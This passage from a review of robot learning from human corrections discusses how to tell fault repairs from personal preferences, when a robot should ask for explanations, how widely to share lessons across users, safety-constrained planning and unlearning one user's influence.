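The researchers have not yet tested this with users, but they plan to study how people choose between moving the robot and moving the scene. People might find it natural to slide a laptop aside, but less natural to watch the robot repeat a bad motion several times. The researchers' virtual arm makes these repetitions safer but requires special equipment.

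Scene edits identify what the person objected to, which doesn't establish a fault but could help reveal one. FERRET, Ngui and colleagues' system, lets people change a cup from empty to full. If someone rejects a motion with a full mug but accepts it with an empty one, the problem was probably spilling. That would suggest a fault, because keeping the coffee in the mug was already part of the robot's job. If they reject it both times, they may just dislike the route. FERRET has not been tested for this use.

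### Letting the person explain

The customer could settle the question in a few words, such as "there's a pen there" or "I'm left-handed". *QuickLAP* shows how a robot can combine words with a push, although its aim is to learn weights. One call to a language model picks out the features that the person is talking about. A second suggests how much each weight should change and how confident it is. The change to the weight of feature $i$ is

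$$\Delta\theta_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2\,\Delta\Phi_i+\mu_i}{\Lambda_i\sigma_i^2+1}$$

where $\Delta\Phi_i$ comes from the push and $\mu_i$ from the words. $\sigma_i^2$ is large when the language model is unsure, and $\Lambda_i$ is large when the person wasn't talking about that feature.

Suppose a push lowers closeness to the laptop by 0.6 and accidentally raises height by 0.2, while the person says, "Keep away from the laptop." If $\Lambda$ is 2, $\sigma^2$ is 0.5 and $\mu$ is −0.5 for the laptop, its weight falls by 0.4. For height, let $\Lambda$ be 200 and $\sigma^2$ be very large, since the person didn't mention height. The height weight then rises by only 0.001. Learning from the push alone, with a learning rate of 0.5, would have raised it by 0.1.

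Fifteen non-experts tried *QuickLAP* in a driving simulator, correcting a car with a steering wheel while they spoke. The car's learned behaviour had a lower error with *QuickLAP* than with physical corrections alone (p = 0.040) or language alone (p = 0.015). Participants found *QuickLAP* easier to understand and more collaborative than physical corrections alone, but not significantly easier to use. Some spoke indirectly, asking the car to "move to the right lane" when the objective was to avoid cones.

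Recording, transcribing and interpreting the words took about 3 to 6 seconds. That is fast enough for deciding what to store but far too slow for deciding whether to let someone level a tipping mug.

The update also discards the person's words, which are the most useful information for telling a fault from a new preference. "You're spilling it" and "I like it level" could change the tilt weight by the same amount, even though the first describes a fault and the second sounds like a preference. To tell them apart, the robot would have to keep the sentence along with the new weight. Even then, people don't always give their real reason, and a customer may say only "not there", which explains very little.

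### When a question is worth the interruption

If the person doesn't explain the push, the robot can ask why. Merker and colleagues tested a robot that got better demonstrations by naming the feature it was unsure of, with a fixed sentence such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop." This can clarify a feature's weight, but the customer's answer might not reveal whether she was avoiding a pen or using her left hand.

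Asking her whether the robot was at fault may not work well either, because she doesn't know the robot's specification and people sometimes misjudge whether a robot is about to fail. "What was wrong with putting it there?" is easier to answer. The robot or its developer can then compare her answer with the standard that already applied.

Answering questions also takes effort. *EgoAsk* (2026) tested three ways of teaching a household robot about people's belongings. In one, people decided what the robot needed to know. In the other two, the robot asked questions, either during the task or afterwards. The scores below measure how burdened participants felt.

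| | User-led teaching | Questions during the task | Questions after the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing what the robot didn't know | 4.67 | 2.72 | 2.87 |
| Interruptions | 2.52 | 3.20 | 2.28 |

Questions reduced the work of keeping track of what the robot knew. Asking them after the task avoided most of the interruption, but people then reported the greatest need to reconstruct what had happened. The study was about objects, not pushes, so these scores are only a rough guide to how the customer would feel.

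The best time to ask may be the first natural pause. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) describes an experiment by Bailey and co-authors in which people working on a computer were slower, more anxious and more likely to make errors when interrupted in the middle of a task than when interrupted between tasks. For the coffee robot, the pause comes when the mug is safely on the table and the customer still remembers why she moved it.

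The earlier calculation can take this into account. If asking a question while the customer is holding the arm carries a loss of 4, that is more than the expected loss of 3.75 from storing a preference, so the robot shouldn't ask yet. Once the mug is down and the loss from asking has dropped to 1, it should ask. If she has made the same correction six times, one question can cover all six.

The robot should usually try Li and colleagues' method before asking any question, because the person doesn't have to do anything extra. Scene edits make sense when the robot doesn't know which object matters and the person is willing to help. A spoken explanation is probably the easiest way to learn the reason for a push, as long as the robot stores the reason as well as the new weight.

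If the person leaves the room before the robot can ask, the robot can still leave the mug where she put it and save the recording. It can wait to store the push as either a fault correction or a new preference until another push or a developer's review provides more evidence.

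## Deciding where a correction applies and testing it in new places

Suppose the customer who moved her mug to the left of the laptop has explained that she is left-handed. The robot can now store the push as a preference, but it still has to decide whether that preference applies only to her, to everyone at her table, or to every home with the same model of robot.

### Why new places make mistakes more costly

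A robot in a new home meets objects, people and house rules that its designers didn't know about. Its policy is also less reliable because the home looks different from the places in its training data. So people have more faults to correct and more preferences to teach when the robot has the least history for telling the two apart. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) argues that more data and better prior knowledge alone won't solve the problems of real-world use.

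Some commercial robots already work in these conditions. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that a robot running its π*0.6 model had folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a home that was new to it. The company also says that its partner Weave makes laundry-folding robots and ships them to new customers every week. By Physical Intelligence's own figures, interventions per load of laundry fell by 50% and repeated missed grasps by 42% when it added Weave's data to the model's pre-training, the broad first stage of its training.

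The result supports sharing data about faults, since any household would want the robot to stop missing the shirt. But the number of interventions doesn't show why people stepped in, and it could fall even if one household's way of folding towels had spread to the others.

House rules cause a similar problem. *COMMET* (2025), a system for household robots, handles four kinds of disruption: a missing object, a person using the space the robot needs, an object in the wrong state (such as a full container), and a second person who gives the robot an order during a task. Each disruption has several possible solutions, and the right one depends on the user and the context. A robot that waits for someone to leave the kitchen counter is not at fault, even if a particular household would prefer that it ask them to move.

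### How far a lesson can reach

The same push on the mug could justify a lesson of almost any reach:

| Reach | Example | When the lesson ends |
|---|---|---|
| This run | Put the mug on the left because a pen is in the way | When the mug is down |
| This object | Keep away from the cracked vase | When the vase is gone |
| This person | Put her mug on the left because she is left-handed | When she changes her mind |
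| This site | Never put drinks on the piano | When the household changes the rule |
| Every robot of the model | Stop tipping full mugs | When the developer replaces the repair |

Whether to share a lesson with other users depends on how likely it is to suit them and how much each mistake costs. Let $p$ be the probability that the lesson suits another user. Let $r$ be the cost if they want the lesson but have to teach it themselves, and $w$ the cost if they get it and don't want it. Sharing is better when

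$$p\,r>(1-p)\,w,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{w}{r+w}$$

For example, suppose it takes one push to teach the robot where to put a mug and three to undo an unwanted habit. The company should share the customer's preference only if more than 75% of other users would want it. If the correction instead stops the robot from tipping the mug, a user whose robot doesn't learn it gets a spill, which might be as bad as 20 pushes. Sharing the repair is then worthwhile if it would suit more than 13% of other users. This is the basic case for applying preferences narrowly by default and fault repairs more widely.

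The developer has to verify a fault before sharing its repair, because a bad repair could cause spills in every home. The developer also has to find out how many robots have the fault. If one arm tips mugs because its wrist is loose, a change that compensates for the loose wrist would make robots with working wrists tip mugs too.

The main objection to narrow lessons is that people have to repeat themselves. The customer might teach the robot about her mug at the kitchen table, again at her desk, and again with a glass. One answer is to apply a lesson more widely for the same person well before sharing it with anyone else. In *Coloring Between the Lines* (2025), a mealtime robot learned over four meals in a web interface what a participant didn't want it to block from view. At the fifth meal, a real robot moved the plate out of the way without being told, then did the same with a drink, which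 hadn't appeared at the earlier meals. This was a demonstration with one person, but it shows how a preference can carry over to a new object without affecting other users.

The reason behind a preference helps determine how far to extend it. *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback* (2024) describes a method that stores household preferences with explanations and conditions. One user wants the robot to put away pots and pans later if the user is asleep at the weekend, because the job is noisy. A robot that stores this reason, rather than only a rule about pots, can also postpone the vacuuming.

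Robots can also apply a lesson to new users once enough people have taught the same thing. *Reimagining Social Robots as Recommender Systems* (2026) describes personalisation for individuals, for groups and for everyone, and notes that developers can combine individual preferences to produce the two broader levels. A company might learn that left-handed people usually want their mugs on the left, and have the robot offer to put a new left-handed customer's mug there.

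For a neural network without explicit preferences, deciding where a correction applies includes deciding in which situations it should take effect. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) trains a second network, called a gate, to switch a learned correction on and off. A gate trained on moments during human corrections never switched on in 10 runs without a person, presumably because those moments look different when nobody is moving the arm. A gate trained on the moments just before people stepped in switched on in all 10. It kept corrections active for only 8.5% of the time in a marker-insertion task and 21.3% in a cup task. But in marker-task data it hadn't trained on, it identified only 17 of the 36 moments when people had started a correction. The gate also responds only to the situation, so telling the customer from her housemate would still require a separate method.

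### When people disagree

Separate profiles work well when each person has their own mug. *CarryOn* (2026), a system with a lasting memory of its users, includes a test of whether the robot keeps two people's profiles apart. The robot stores both profiles before one of the people makes a request.

A push on the arm doesn't identify the person who pushed. If the robot can't tell who it was, it should apply the change to the current run and leave everyone's profile unchanged.

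Profiles don't settle disputes about something people share. If one housemate wants the only lamp near the sofa and the other wants it near the desk, the robot can't satisfy both, and a spot halfway between could be useless to both. In *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025) propose treating preferences as arguments that support or attack each other. The robot recalculates the strength of these arguments as it observes new information. In their case study, it mediates between a caregiver and a care recipient during a test of the recipient's frailty. For example, the caregiver might want to finish the test quickly while the recipient wants a rest, and signs of tiredness could strengthen the argument for resting.

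This gives the robot a consistent way to handle disagreement, but someone still has to decide how much each person's argument counts at the start. It would be wrong, for instance, to let whoever pushes the robot most often win, because a frail person may not be able to push as often or as hard as their caregiver.

### Preferences that would breach a safety limit

A customer might want her coffee delivered faster than the robot can safely move near her face. The robot should go as fast as the limit allows and tell her why it won't go faster. One way to guarantee this is to apply the safety limits first and use preferences only to choose among the remaining plans:

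$$\xi^*=\arg\max_{\xi\in\mathcal S}R(\xi;\theta_{person})$$

Here $\mathcal S$ is the set of trajectories that respect every safety limit, including any limit on contact force, and $\theta_{person}$ contains the person's weights. Her preference can't move the robot outside $\mathcal S$, however many times she pushes the arm to hurry it. A single weighted sum doesn't guarantee this.

*Coloring Between the Lines* takes this approach, personalising the robot's behaviour within its planning constraints. It also warns against making assistive robots entirely inflexible for the sake of safety, because users with different needs consistently ask for personalisation. A limit on how close a spoon may come to someone's face could make a feeding robot useless to a person who can't lean forward. A push shouldn't be enough to change such a limit, and someone qualified to judge the risk should review the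 change first.

### Changes of mind and undoing a lesson

People also change their minds. In one *CarryOn* test, the user states a preference in a conversation, the researchers restart the program, and the user then asks for a sandwich without repeating the preference. In another version, the user revises their dietary preference before making the same request.

If the robot stores preferences separately, it can replace an old one with a new one. Shek and colleagues' method would make this fairly easy, because a push changes only the values stored for particular objects. Restoring the earlier values would undo what the robot learned from the push.

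Removing a lesson from a network that several people have trained is much harder. Pathak and Krishna compared ways of removing one simulated user's influence with the ideal result, a robot that the user had never taught. Deleting the user's corrections and retraining on all the others at once produced a different robot from the ideal, mainly because it lost the order of the training sessions. Another method went back to the version saved before the user's first session and repeated everyone else's sessions in order. When users had corrected the robot by taking over completely, this came as close to the ideal as random variation in training allowed.

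When users had only nudged the robot, at mid-range strengths, no method fully removed one person's influence, because it was mixed into other people's recorded nudges. This could be a problem for physical corrections, because a light push on a moving arm may be closer to a nudge than to a takeover.

One person's corrections also kept affecting the robot after training continued without that person. One simulated user had taught the robot to prefer a particular gap in a wall, and at first the robot used that gap 66 percentage points more often than the ideal robot did. After eight more rounds with users who all preferred the other gap, the difference was still 10 points, because the training kept reusing the old corrections. When the researchers deleted those corrections before continuing, the difference fell to 1 point.

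Giving each user a small add-on network may not solve the problem. When Pathak and Krishna deleted one user's add-on, the simulated arm's success rate dropped from 76% to 2%. Each add-on had trained while the others were active, so the remaining ones didn't work properly without it.

These methods remove everything a person taught, which may be right if the person withdraws consent. If the left-handed customer moves out, her housemates will want the robot to forget where she liked her mug but still avoid tipping theirs. To do that, the company would need to log the reason for each correction as well as who made it. Pathak and Krishna point out that such logs are a privacy risk, so a removal request also means deleting the person's records after retraining.

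### Showing people what the robot has learned

People can't ask the robot to forget a lesson if they don't know it has learned one. The robot could describe the lesson, preview its next motion or mark the places where it is unsure.

*A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) includes an experiment on whether such displays help. Twelve people physically corrected an arm that was learning to assemble a chair. In one condition, they had only the arm's motion to go by. In another, a screen showed the points the arm planned to reach, green where it was confident and red where it was unsure. In the third, a headset drew the points in the workspace, and a wristband squeezed when the arm approached one it was unsure about.

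In 35% of trials without a display, people misread which chair leg the robot was working on and corrected the wrong part of the task. They never did so with either display. The robot also learned to place the legs more accurately with the displays, and most accurately with the headset and wristband. Participants preferred either display to none, although several found the headset heavy and uncomfortable.

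This is good evidence that people correct a robot better when they can see what it intends to do. Watching its motion may not be enough to show them what it has misunderstood. In Merker and colleagues' study, participants who watched the robot's current motion often failed to identify the feature it was unsure about, but those who heard the feature's name mostly concentrated on it. Naming the feature improved the learned reward only when the robot also gave the new demonstrations extra weight for that feature. Without the weighting, the reward fell by 0.017 on average. Participants didn't find the explanations less work, and five of the 12 preferred them, the same number who preferred watching the robot.

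Neither study tested whether people understood where a lesson would apply. A video of one delivery could leave the customer thinking that the robot will put everyone's mug on the left. Two previews would be clearer, one with her mug on the left and one with her housemate's on the right. A message could add, "I'll put your mug on the left at any table. Other people's mugs will stay on the right." She could then narrow the lesson, widen it or delete it. The message should be brief, since the 2023 review cites an experiment by Struckmeier and co-authors in which people spotted a robot's errors better with short, focused explanations than with longer ones.

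### A test with two users and several unseen places

Researchers could test whether a robot applies lessons in the right places by recruiting people in pairs. The first person would teach the robot in one kitchen, then both would use it in four others with different tables, seats and objects. Shek and colleagues tested their robot in new scenes, and *ARMADA* (2025) collected towel-folding data in three scenes and tested the robot in a fourth. Neither design shows what happens to a second user with different preferences.

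The first person's session should include four situations:

- **Accidental bumps:** the person does a jigsaw puzzle within reach of a slow, soft arm, so that some contacts happen naturally.
- **Faults:** the arm sometimes tips a cup of dry rice.
- **Preferences:** the arm carries the cup safely but leaves room for choice about its height, route and final position.
- **Mixed cases:** the cup tips while the arm is also taking a route the person dislikes.

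Half the participants would choose their own preferences and write them down before they start. The others would receive assigned preferences, which make participants easier to compare. Researchers should also ask everyone afterwards what they were trying to teach, as the survey in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* did.

Each pair would use one of three versions of the robot: one that applies each lesson only to the person who taught it, one that shares every lesson, and one that tries to share only fault repairs. All three should start with the same success rate, because Wang and colleagues found that people's corrections depend on how good the robot is. The tests also need safety limits that no version can change. *Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026), a study of caregiving robots, used an emergency stop triggered by excessive force and left its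 unconstrained version out of tests with sharp tools.

| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Repeat corrections | Pushes for something the person has already taught |
| Effort | Force and time spent pushing |
| Wrongly changed behaviour | Parts of the motion that were acceptable before the lesson and aren't afterwards |
| Spread to other users | Change in the second person's results after the first person teaches |

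Fewer interventions would be encouraging but hard to interpret on their own. In *ARMADA*, the intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points over three rounds, compared with 8.8 points for an older system, but *ARMADA* had needed more interventions to begin with. People also leave some failures uncorrected, so both participants should judge every run, including those they didn't correct.

The test should last long enough for lessons to accumulate. In one simulated comparison in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026), a robot with a fixed policy and a growing memory succeeded in 61% of trials during deployment but only 6% of later test trials.

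Teaching in several places may also help. In *RoboPocket* (2026), people used phones to correct a block-sorting policy in four rooms. With 48 corrections from one room, the policy scored 0.86 there and 0.87 in the others. With 12 from each room, it scored 0.81 in the first room and 0.93 in the others. But those other rooms had supplied some of the corrections, so the result doesn't show how well the policy would work somewhere new.

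The results for each person matter more than the average. In an invented example, one user teaches the robot to stop tipping mugs and to put them on the left. The robot applies both lessons when serving a second user, who wants mugs on the right. Each person then judges 20 deliveries in kitchens new to the robot, and a delivery succeeds only if nothing spills and the mug is where that person wants it.

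| Invented results | Successful | Spilled | Wrong place |
|---|---|---|---|
| First user, before teaching | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| First user, after teaching | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| Second user, before teaching | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| Second user, after teaching | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Both users, before teaching | 24 of 40 (60%) | 10 | 6 |
| Both users, after teaching | 28 of 40 (70%) | 2 | 10 |

Average success rises from 60% to 70%, but the second user's success rate falls from 70% to 50%. The repair saves the second user three spills, but seven more mugs end up in the wrong place. If the robot had shared only the repair, and misplaced mugs had stayed at two, the second user would have had 17 successful deliveries instead of 10.
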